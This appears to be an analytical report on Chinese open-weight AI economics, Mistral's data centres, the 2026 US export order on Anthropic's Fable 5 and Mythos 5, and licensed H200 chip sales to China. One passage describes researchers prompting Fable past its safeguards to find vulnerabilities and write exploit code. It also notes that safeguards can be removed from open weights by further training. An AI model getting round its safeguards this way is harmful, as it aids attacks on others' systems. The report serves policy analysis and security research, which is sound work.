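Chinese developers' consumer apps have many users but earn little. ByteDance's Doubao has about 380 million monthly users, Alibaba's Qwen app 170 million and DeepSeek's 130 million. In the first nine months of 2025, about 6% of MiniMax's app users paid, slightly more than the roughly 5% reported for ChatGPT. But a standard subscription to MiniMax's video generator costs as little as 55 yuan (about $8), compared with $20 for ChatGPT Plus. After paying the direct costs of providing its apps, MiniMax kept only 4.7% of their revenue (its gross margin).

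Companies that publish weights face competition when they sell access to their own models. In the 24 hours before 16 September, outside hosts handled about 75% of the OpenRouter traffic for Zhipu's GLM-5, according to EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026). Outside hosts offered DeepSeek's V4 Pro for 87% less than DeepSeek charged, as DonanımHaber's *Çinli yapay zekâlar kullanımda zirvedeler ama gelir üretmekte zorlanıyorlar* reports. Zhipu's gross margin on model access was 24.6% in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI estimates a margin of 70% to 80% for DeepSeek's V4 models, partly because DeepSeek has made inference efficient. An open developer can therefore earn good margins on the few customers it keeps.

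In 2025, Zhipu earned 73.7% of its revenue from custom work, installing models on the premises of customers such as government agencies, state companies and banks, at a gross margin of 48.8%. That share fell to 13.5% in the first half of 2026. Zhipu explained the drop by saying that delivery and maintenance costs did not fall much as this business grew. The share also fell because other revenue grew so fast. Zhipu's annualised revenue rose from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August.

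Chinese developers have begun to seek licence fees from cloud companies that host their open models. Moonshot is seeking up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from hosting Kimi K3, according to a Reuters report that 张 cites. Amazon added GLM-5.3 to its Bedrock service in October 2026 and will share revenue with Zhipu. Moonshot might struggle to enforce its terms in court, because US copyright generally requires a human author and an automated process produces the model's weights. It also has few ways of finding out who uses a copy.

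Alibaba and ByteDance also earn money indirectly. ByteDance's video generator, Seedance, has made short online dramas much cheaper to produce. About 128,000 appeared in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 33,000 in all of 2025. Over 95% of those 128,000 were AI-generated. Their producers then buy advertising on Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese version of TikTok. None of the start-ups owns an advertising platform of that size.

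ByteDance leads the Chinese cloud market by volume of model use. Its cloud, Volcano Engine, handled 49.5% of the tokens requested from models on Chinese public clouds in 2025, according to the market research firm IDC. Revenue from those requests was only about $221 million. If other clouds charged the same per token, the whole market would have been worth less than $450 million, so even a large share of it was a small business. ByteDance has since raised its 2026 target for this revenue to $4 billion. IDC's figure covers only model requests. Alibaba has a far bigger business in renting out computing power, with $7.1 billion in revenue from AI cloud and computing services in a single quarter.

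### Chinese models abroad

A foreign company can use a Chinese open model without dealing with a Chinese cloud. On OpenRouter, Chinese models accounted for 46.4% of tokens in September 2026 and American ones for 35.7%, according to Exame's *OpenAI e Anthropic faturam 10 vezes mais que todas as IAs chinesas* (2026). Anthropic had 14.8% of the tokens but more than half of the spending. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices and switch models, so these figures probably overstate Chinese models' share of the wider market.

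Data from Ramp, which tracks the spending of American businesses, show a smaller shift. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports that among Ramp customers who pay for AI, the share paying for platforms that host open and Chinese models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July. The count includes companies that use these platforms for American open models and leaves out those that run Chinese models on their own servers.

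Customers usually choose Chinese models because of price. Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). Chinese developers therefore most easily win the customers who care least about having the best model, but these customers will also leave for a cheaper one.

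American companies may use Chinese models more than they disclose. Jin and colleagues found that researchers at these companies often mention Qwen and DeepSeek in papers, but that the names almost never appear in US patents. They suspect that lawyers and compliance staff keep them out. Delay could explain part of the gap, since the patent office normally publishes applications 18 months after filing and the Chinese models became popular later than Meta's Llama.

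### Did the export controls produce the open models?

The export controls could have encouraged open models in two ways. Chinese users who feared losing access to American technology had reason to prefer models they could run themselves. Developers short of chips also had reason to let others run their models for them. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes two shocks to Chinese developers in 2022, the chip controls in October and the launch of ChatGPT in November. Because these came only a month apart, the rise of Chinese open models after 2022 could be a response to either.

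Jin and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of US policy by counting how often developers copied, or "forked", software repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared the five weeks before and after four events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022 and the export rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. After these events, weekly forks of repositories related to language models rose by 0.143 per repository among developers they associated with China, and by 0.012 among those they associated with the United States. The difference, 0.131, is about one extra fork a week for every eight repositories.

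This is weak evidence that the controls caused the change. The researchers inferred a developer's country from the time of day, assigning everything up to hour 17 to China and the rest to the United States. If the hours are in universal time, which GitHub uses, the "Chinese" group includes the European working day and the morning in New York. DeepSeek also released its V3 model in late December 2024, within five weeks of the last event, and that release alone could have drawn Chinese developers to such software. Above all, forks measure the copying of software, not companies' reasons for publishing their models. Jin and colleagues describe an association and note that both governments favoured open-source AI before the chip controls.

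Commercial motives explain more of the differences among companies. Alibaba and ByteDance face the same China-wide rules, yet Alibaba published a very large model in August 2026 and ByteDance did not. Alibaba also closed and reopened its largest models within a year, without a matching change in its access to chips. Moonshot demands a share of hosting revenue, as one would expect of a company trying to make money from open models.

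The chip shortage still strengthens the commercial case for open weights, because a developer that cannot serve all its users gives up less by letting others serve them. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) leaves open whether Chinese developers release open models by preference or out of necessity. Most likely, the controls reinforced a strategy that the companies had other good reasons to follow. If so, easier access to chips would lead some start-ups to close their best models, but Alibaba could keep publishing its models to attract cloud customers.

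### The American debate over restricting Chinese models

Moonshot released Kimi K3 months before many analysts expected a Chinese model of that strength. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) predicted that Washington would react with either looser rules so that American companies could stay ahead or tougher measures against Chinese AI. US politicians were already considering ways to stop Chinese developers from training on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation.

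US restrictions on using Chinese models have so far been narrow. Several state governments have banned DeepSeek from official networks, according to The Economist's *Chinese AI models are popular. But can they make money?*, which also cites the forced sale of TikTok's American business as a warning for Chinese platforms. The US government put Zhipu on the Entity List in 2025. The listing restricts what suppliers may send to Zhipu but does not stop Americans from downloading its models, and Amazon later began to host its model. Export controls cover technology going to foreign users, so a general ban on Chinese weights would need a different legal basis.

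Supporters of restrictions worry about dangerous abilities and hidden flaws. Anyone, including a criminal, can remove the safeguards from a published model by training it further. Scientific American quotes the researcher Landay, who warns that users may not know what is in such a model or whether it sends their data elsewhere. The risk to data depends on how people use the model. DeepSeek's own app sends requests to DeepSeek, whereas weights on an American server cannot transmit anything by themselves, though the software around them might. This difference supports the call by Meinhardt and colleagues for policymakers to look closely at how organisations deploy these models.

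Opponents argue that American companies and researchers would lose cheap tools while everyone else kept them. Some would rather compete. Nvidia and other companies have called for more American open models, and the US Department of Energy has started a programme to develop them for science. Both camps can cite Zhipu's handling of GLM-5.3, because the company delayed publishing the model over the danger but then published it anyway. By 16 October, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* listed GLM-5.3 as the open-weight model with the strongest hacking abilities, six to seven months behind the best closed models.

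A ban would work best against large American hosts, because regulators know who they are and can fine them, but it could not retrieve private copies. A day after its release, GLM-5.3-Flash had 12 outside hosts advertising it on one platform alone. Anyone can retrain a model and publish it under a new name, so officials would have to trace its origin before they could enforce a rule against it. Hosts and their customers would bear most of the immediate losses, because little of the spending on a model such as DeepSeek's reaches its developer. A ban would cost Moonshot and Zhipu more if their revenue-sharing agreements with American clouds succeed.

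## Developers outside the United States and China

A developer in France can buy the Nvidia chips that US rules keep from China. The developer still depends on US government decisions, because US export controls apply to those chips even abroad and because American companies run the leading closed models on servers they control.

Few countries can escape this by training their own frontier models. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate that the United States and China account for about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems. They also report that costs at the leading edge multiply by 2 to 3.5 each year. At those rates, a government that could just afford to train today's best model would need 8 to 43 times as much money to train the best one three years later. They think smaller countries can realistically control where models run and who governs their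 use, but cannot train new ones at the leaders' pace.

The French company Mistral trains its own models on Nvidia chips and publishes the weights of its largest ones. It has also begun to build data centres equipped with Nvidia chips.

### Mistral's models

Arthur Mensch, formerly of Google DeepMind, founded Mistral in 2023 with two researchers from Meta, Timothée Lacroix and Guillaume Lample. In May 2026 Mensch told French lawmakers that the company had 1,000 employees, made about 75% of its sales in Europe and aimed for €1 billion in revenue by the end of the year, according to French Tech Journal. If Mistral meets that target, its revenue will be roughly the same as Moonshot's or DeepSeek's.

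Mistral says it trained Large 3, released in December 2025, on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. It released Large 4 as a public preview on 6 October 2026. The model has a trillion parameters and uses 52 billion at a time. Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports that Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia chips. Final training runs for frontier models can use tens of thousands of chips. The number of chips alone does not show how much computation Large 4's training used, which also depends on the type of chip and the length of the run.

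Mistral advertised the preview as an open-weight model before anyone could download it. On 9 October its documentation still listed the weights and licence as "coming soon", whereas Large 3 came with the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Mistral published the weights later that month, after three more weeks of training on coding and computer security. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) describes a sales pitch to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI.

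Mistral compares the released model with other open-weight models on tests that outside organisations designed:

| Test | What it measures | Large 4 | Best other open model shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (Cognition) | Whether a project's maintainer would accept the code | 19.7% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 19.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work through a text-command interface | 41% | GLM-5.3, 40% |
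| Coding Agent Index (Artificial Analysis) | Programming by AI agents | 48% | GLM-5.3, about level |
| Cyber Index (Artificial Analysis) | Finding, reproducing and repairing software flaws | 51% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 57% |

These scores put Large 4 about level with the best Chinese open models at coding. Its leads on the first two tests are too small to be strong evidence, particularly since Mistral chose which results to show. Mistral also claims to lead open models in defensive security, but its own chart shows DeepSeek and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro ahead. In blind comparisons by the data company Surge, graders preferred Large 4's code to GLM-5.3's on 64% of prompts and to DeepSeek's on 56%. They preferred it to code from Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 on only 22%.

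Large 4's clearer advantage is that it used 47% fewer tokens per task than GLM-5.3 on the Coding Agent Index. If both models needed the same amount of computing per token, the same hardware could complete nearly twice as many tasks with Large 4, which matters to a company with few chips.

### Mistral's data centres

Mistral opened its first large computing site in autumn 2025 at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. The French operator Eclairion hosts the site, which had 40 megawatts of power and a target of 100, according to LeMagIT's *Mistral AI met un deuxième pied (et 1,2 milliard d’euros) dans l’infrastructure*. In 2026 Mistral took on its first debt for infrastructure, borrowing €723 million from seven banks to equip a 44-megawatt data centre in the same town, according to Techzine's *Mistral raises €723M to expand its AI infrastructure*.

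Accounts of how many chips Mistral has differ. LeMagIT reports 18,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs near Paris, while Techzine reports 13,800 GB300s at the debt-funded site and describes each GB300 as a processor joined to two GPUs. Adding both counts and treating each GPU as three H100s gives a deliberately generous estimate of (18,000 + 27,600) × 3, or about 137,000 H100e. That is less than a quarter of the 600,000 that Epoch AI estimated for SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five American frontier developers, at the end of 2025. Mistral's true figure is probably much lower, because the two counts may overlap.

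Mistral is spending another €1.2 billion on a data centre in Borlänge, Sweden, due to open in 2027. The Swedish company EcoDataCenter will design, build and operate it, and it will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell, according to Data Centre & Network News' *Mistral AI and EcoDataCenter to build data centre in Sweden*. A much larger campus near Paris, in partnership with Nvidia, the French state investment bank Bpifrance and the United Arab Emirates fund MGX, should follow in 2028. In May 2026 VentureBeat reported that Mistral was targeting 200 megawatts of capacity by 2027 and 1,000 megawatts by 2030.

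To help finance this, Mistral sells capacity years ahead through multi-year commitments called European Compute Units, which entitle customers to use computing sites that Mistral builds. *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists ASML, the travel technology company Amadeus and the shipping group CMA CGM among the first buyers. The gigawatt in that title is Mistral's upper target for 2030. Mistral explains in *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) that the commitments will help determine how much capacity it builds, and where.

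One of Mistral's largest customers is an American company, Microsoft. In July 2026 it agreed to use part of Mistral's European GPU capacity under a contract worth several billion dollars, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026). The contract gives Mistral income to build more capacity, but European customers cannot use the capacity that Microsoft takes.

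Mistral also rents capacity to customers who want other companies' models. In August it announced that it would host Zhipu's GLM-5.2, so a European company can use a Chinese model on a French company's servers. Customers can choose whether their requests run in Europe or the United States, though Mistral may make limited transfers of data to subcontractors elsewhere.

### Who supplies each layer

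| Layer | Mistral's supplier | Who could withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia | Nvidia, or the US government through a licence requirement |
| Fabrication | TSMC in Taiwan | TSMC, or the US government through its rules on foreign-made chips |
| Chip software | Largely Nvidia | Nvidia, for updates and support |
| Sites | Eclairion and EcoDataCenter | The operators |
| Money for expansion | Banks, shareholders and advance customers | Any of them, for future projects |
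| Models | Mistral | Mistral, for its hosted service; nobody, for weights already downloaded |

Nvidia supplies the chips, owns shares in Mistral and is a partner in the 2028 campus. It says Large 3 uses Nvidia's Dynamo software to divide the work of answering requests among many chips. The company also offers a version of the model compressed into NVFP4, its own 4-bit number format. Another chip company could adapt the published weights to its hardware, but somebody would have to repeat that engineering.

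Mistral's shareholders have less power to interrupt its work than its chip supplier does. The Straits Times' *Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round* (2026) reports that ASML bought 11% in 2025 and that Samsung led a €3 billion round in September 2026, which valued Mistral at over €21 billion, so all the investors in that round together bought at most about 14% of the company. FrenchWeb's *Avec 3 milliards d’euros, MISTRAL change de métier* reports that a company that sells infrastructure has to secure land and electricity and replace thousands of GPUs before they become outdated. Mistral's expansion therefore creates new dependencies with each layer it adds.

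### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Most buyers of frontier AI send requests to an American company that runs the models. In June 2026 the US government stopped one such company from answering foreigners' requests.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Fable to the public with strong safeguards against hacking and gave Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, only to selected partners who defend computer systems.

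On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring an individual licence before it could export either of two AI models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes the letter from a copy seen by Bloomberg News. The requirement included "deemed exports", in which a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. A bank in Paris, a Canadian programmer in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign employees lost the right to use the models. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

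The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they connected, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, and left its other models running. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, the company said it would comply but objected that a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases if it follows a transparent procedure set out in law.

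Amazon researchers reported the flaw. They had found a way to prompt Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the order kept foreign customers from an ability they could still get from a Chinese company.

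Officials may also have acted because they feared that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities through distillation. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions reporting of this fear, but the reporting relied on one source, and Anthropic said the government had never raised the matter.

Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June to let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to Reddie (2026), *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. He left the requirement for Fable in place. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June after a review of the security concerns, according to Miller (2026), *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored global access to Fable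 the next day, 19 days after the cut-off.

Anthropic trained a new filter to get this result. The filter blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also refuses harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to new models and their safeguards, notify officials of serious weaknesses, and supply staff and compute for joint research. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reports that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

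### The legal grounds

Lutnick cited two legal grounds for the order, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The first is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a rule under which BIS can tell a company that it needs a licence because its product might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to restrict every foreigner in every country.

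The order also treated the use of a model over a network as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had advised companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked that authority. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to cancel the order, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

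These doubts did little to help foreign customers, because Anthropic stopped the service within hours, long before a court could have heard a case. The November 2026 rule has since deleted the export entry for closed model weights, but Lutnick had not relied on that entry, so deleting it does not prevent a similar letter in future.

### How buyers responded

Three days after the cut-off, the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, published *Dependence Day?* (2026). The council saw the order as a step towards making such interruptions of foreign services normal. The European Commission treated the episode as another reason for Europe to rely less on foreign technology, according to The Next Web. DW reported that Germany's interior minister wanted his country to catch up urgently in AI.

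Mensch used the episode to argue for models that customers can run themselves. Microsoft's contract, Samsung's investment and the first European Compute Units followed within three months. At most, the order made an existing sales argument more credible. The timing does not show that the order caused these developments, since Mistral had announced its Swedish site and its gigawatt target before June.

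A customer who switches to open weights gives up some capability, and the loss is largest in hacking, the field that prompted the order. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3 by the British and American government institutes that test AI models. On a simulated company network where a full break-in took 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. It completed the break-in once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. In 41 tests of attacks on browser software, Kimi K3 never took full control of the target program, while the best closed models did so in 20 tests on average.

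The institutes tested the closed models with their safeguards switched off, so an ordinary customer of Fable would have seen a smaller gap. Defenders also need to find and repair flaws more than they need to complete attacks. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore treat open models as one form of insurance among several. They also recommend sharing computing capacity between countries and signing agreements that guarantee access to American models. They recommend basic security work too, because most successful attacks still exploit familiar weaknesses.

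### American chips in European data centres

On 12 June, a company running a published Mistral model on its own servers would have been unaffected. Anthropic could switch off Fable because every request passed through computers it controlled. Requests from Mistral's customers don't pass through Nvidia's computers, so if the US government ordered Nvidia to stop supplying Mistral, the chips already in Bruyères-le-Châtel would keep working.

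The harm to Mistral would come later. After three years without new Nvidia chips, its hardware would be about a quarter as fast as its competitors' latest, if Nvidia's chips kept getting faster at the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues measured. Mistral would also have trouble replacing broken parts and would lose Nvidia's help with software.

An interruption in chip deliveries would stop growth sooner. Mistral had about 40 megawatts in operation in May 2026, a fifth of its target for 2027 and 4% of its target for 2030. The rest depends on chips that Nvidia has yet to deliver, and Mistral has already sold some of this future capacity to customers. An interruption in the next year or two would prevent Mistral from adding most of its planned capacity but barely affect what it already runs.

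US officials have the legal means to cause such an interruption. The foreign direct product rule covers advanced chips worldwide, and BIS can impose a licence requirement by writing to a single company. The November 2026 rule added licence requirements for five countries, but not for France or Sweden. Leaving them out was a policy choice, and the order to Anthropic is evidence that the US government will sometimes act against customers in allied countries without warning. An embargo on Mistral would be a more deliberate act than that order, which cut allied users off from Fable as a side effect of a dispute over one model's safeguards.

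Developers that changed chip suppliers would still depend on the United States, because the other large designers of AI chips are also American, except for Huawei, whose output is small. US rules also limit whom a cloud provider may serve, because they now cover some remote use of American chips in other countries. Mistral may therefore need US permission to rent its French data centre to certain Chinese customers.

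Owning chips therefore protects a developer's ability to run its existing models more than its ability to train new ones. Mistral could keep serving Large 4 on its present chips for years, though demand might outgrow them. Anyone who had downloaded the weights could also keep running the model on their own chips. To train a competitive successor, Mistral would need more and newer chips, which come from Nvidia.

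## Licensed sales to China: the H20 and the H200

A Chinese company needs approval from both the US and Chinese governments to buy Nvidia's data-centre chips legally. BIS decides which chips Nvidia may ship and to whom, and Chinese officials decide whether those chips may enter the mainland. During 2025 and 2026, each government at times blocked sales that the other allowed. As a result, far fewer chips arrived than BIS had licensed or Chinese companies wanted.

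### The H20

When the October 2023 rule ended sales of the H800, Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just outside entry 3A090. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 falls outside that entry only if its performance density is below 3.2, which requires a die larger than 750 square millimetres (2,400 ÷ 3.2). Nvidia kept the large Hopper die and removed most of its arithmetic speed. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832, at least 6.6 times that of the H20, although IFP puts the ratio at almost six.

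The H20 kept the Hopper family's fast memory, which the export thresholds don't cover and which matters most for inference. It was therefore poor value for training large models but quite good at answering users' requests, and it ran the CUDA software that Chinese developers already used.

China imported about $18 billion worth of H20s before April 2025, when the US government stopped the trade by requiring a licence. Smugglers kept supplying other Nvidia chips in the meantime. That summer the government agreed to license the H20, but by December it had approved only limited quantities.

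By then Chinese officials had turned against the chip. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that in August 2025 they steered state-backed organisations and infrastructure projects away from it, and that buyers cancelled many contracts. IFP reports that regulators later banned imports of the H20 and of the RTX 6000D, another cut-down Nvidia chip. The official aim was to promote Chinese alternatives. The April block had also shown Chinese buyers again how suddenly they could lose an American supplier.

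### The rule of January 2026

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. According to Tom's Hardware, US officials worried that outright bans were speeding up Chinese chip development, and hoped that selling China a chip one generation behind the best would slow it, while Blackwell and later chips remained banned. Nvidia had also lobbied hard for the change. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, led the campaign and spoke to officials several times a day.

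In January 2026, BIS put the decision into a rule that replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to the performance of the H200 and AMD's MI325X. Financial Express (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity shipped for use in the United States, and sales may not take production capacity away from American buyers. The Chinese customer has to screen its users, and an independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips.

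The testing requirement also lets the US government tax the trade. Nvidia has to bring each H200 from Taiwan to the United States before sending it to China, and the government charges a 25% tariff when the chip enters the US. On a chip valued at $27,000, the price reportedly offered to Chinese buyers, the tariff would be $6,750.

The 50% cap would allow large sales to China because it is a share of everything shipped to American users, including chips they bought before most customers moved on to Blackwell. Recorded sales of the H100 and H200 together fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated from past sales that the cap would permit between 787,000 and one million H200s. One million H200s would have had about four times the computing power of all the AI chips that IFP expected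 China to make in 2026.

Chinese buyers had some input on the conditions. BIS showed Nvidia its draft terms in early 2026, and Nvidia collected edits from Alibaba and ByteDance, according to a congressional summary of testimony by Teter, an Nvidia lawyer, in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). Teter then presented the companies' position on a call with US agencies, at the request of Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. It is unclear whether BIS adopted any of their changes.

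### What BIS approved

Export licences are normally confidential, but on 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish those for AI chips going to China. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports requests for 3.4 million chips and approvals for more than 879,000, about a quarter of the number requested. Báo Quảng Ninh (2026), a Vietnamese newspaper, gives the exact figure as 879,868 H200 and MI325X chips, in 21 applications that BIS had approved by 11 May.

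That total falls within IFP's estimate of how many H200s the cap would allow, so BIS may have had little room to approve many more. If all the chips were H200s, they would equal roughly 880,000 H100e, about half of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

BIS cleared all the chips that Tencent (150,000), Baidu (43,000) and the carmaker BYD (4,000) requested, but only 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 that Alibaba wanted, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

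All four companies are on a Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official quoted in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026), called that share "astonishing" and doubted that BIS had seriously reviewed the security risks. His point is somewhat weakened by the fact that only Tencent, which accounts for 17% of the approved chips, was on the list throughout the licensing period. The Pentagon added the other three in February 2026, withdrew them soon afterwards and listed them again in June, after BIS had approved their licences.

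### What reached China

A licence does not show that a sale took place. *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the published records mark the entries "Approved, not shipped". In May about ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy the H200, but none had received any. Kessler told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, also described that month's deliveries as negligible.

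Chinese import policy was the main obstacle. Soon after Trump's announcement, Chinese officials asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they needed and for what. They considered making companies show that they were also buying Chinese accelerators. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, citing The Information, reports that officials told companies in July 2026 that they could apply to import limited numbers for training but should give Chinese chips priority for inference. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. This policy admitted the H200 for training, where Chinese chips were weakest, and kept the inference market for domestic suppliers.

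ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200 deliveries in August. Each had a US licence for up to about 100,000 chips, but Chinese officials required most of them to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that the chips were supposed to remain in Hong Kong, which does not have enough electricity to run them.

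Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by early November. One source said that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 in the preceding months. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October, which provides a rough check on these figures.

| Stage | Number of chips | Date |
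|---|---|---|
| Requested from BIS | Over 3.4 million | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Approved by BIS | 879,868 | By 11 May 2026 |
| Sold, according to Nvidia's revenue | Roughly 90,000, at $27,000 each | Quarter ending 25 October 2026 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | Early November 2026 |
| Delivered to the mainland | About 10,000 each for several companies | By early November 2026 |

Licensed sales are too small to explain the Hong Kong stock. In the previous quarter, licensed sales to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, or at most another 40,000 chips at that price. Even if every chip sold in both quarters went to Hong Kong, well over 400,000 of the 600,000 would remain unexplained. Nvidia may still own most of the stock, or the sources may have overestimated it. A stock of 600,000 is physically possible, since IFP calculated in March that Nvidia had up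 to 950,000 H200s on hand.

If Chinese companies own the chips, they may need only an import permit, but if the chips belong to Nvidia, it must also be willing to sell them. Admitting all 600,000 would give Chinese developers as many H100e at once as SpaceXAI used at the end of 2025.

Weak demand does not explain the stock. At the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is over $110,000 per chip, counting the rest of the server, compared with $27,000 for a chip bought directly. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules, with a combined list price of over $35 billion.

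### Nvidia stops shipping

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

The halt has several possible explanations. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University said China had largely refused deliveries before the halt. Nvidia may therefore have given up on the trade. Politics in Washington had also changed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned on 12 November in a scandal that drew new attention to chip smuggling. The day before Kress spoke, BIS had released its rule on remote access,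 though that rule did not withdraw the H200 licences.

Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen on 19 November, but they announced no change for the H200. Neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese account of the talks mentioned chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). The Chinese account included a general promise of more cooperation on AI. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who thought China's priority was to prevent further controls. The US-China trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and the two leaders were expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

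The US government left the licensing policy in place. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that he saw no need yet for tighter limits on Nvidia's older chips. Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026) reports that the board reinstated Huang, the best-known advocate of selling to China, on 23 November. By early December there was still no public sign that shipments had restarted.

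### The argument over selling

Huang and other technology executives argue that exports pay for American research and keep foreign developers dependent on American technology. In April 2026 Huang said conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He also warned that keeping American companies out would help their Chinese competitors. Without Nvidia's chips, Chinese buyers might order from Huawei, whose software improves as more developers use it. Kessler defended the January rule on similar grounds, saying controlled H200 sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

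Opponents of the sales care most about total compute. IFP estimated in December 2025 that, with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new AI compute in 2026 as China. Unlimited H200 sales would reduce that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The ranges are wide because IFP varied Chinese demand and the extent to which American developers use Blackwell's fast 4-bit arithmetic, which Hopper chips such as the H200 lack. IFP also calculated that a Chinese laboratory could build an H200 training cluster as powerful as an American Blackwell cluster for about 50% more money.

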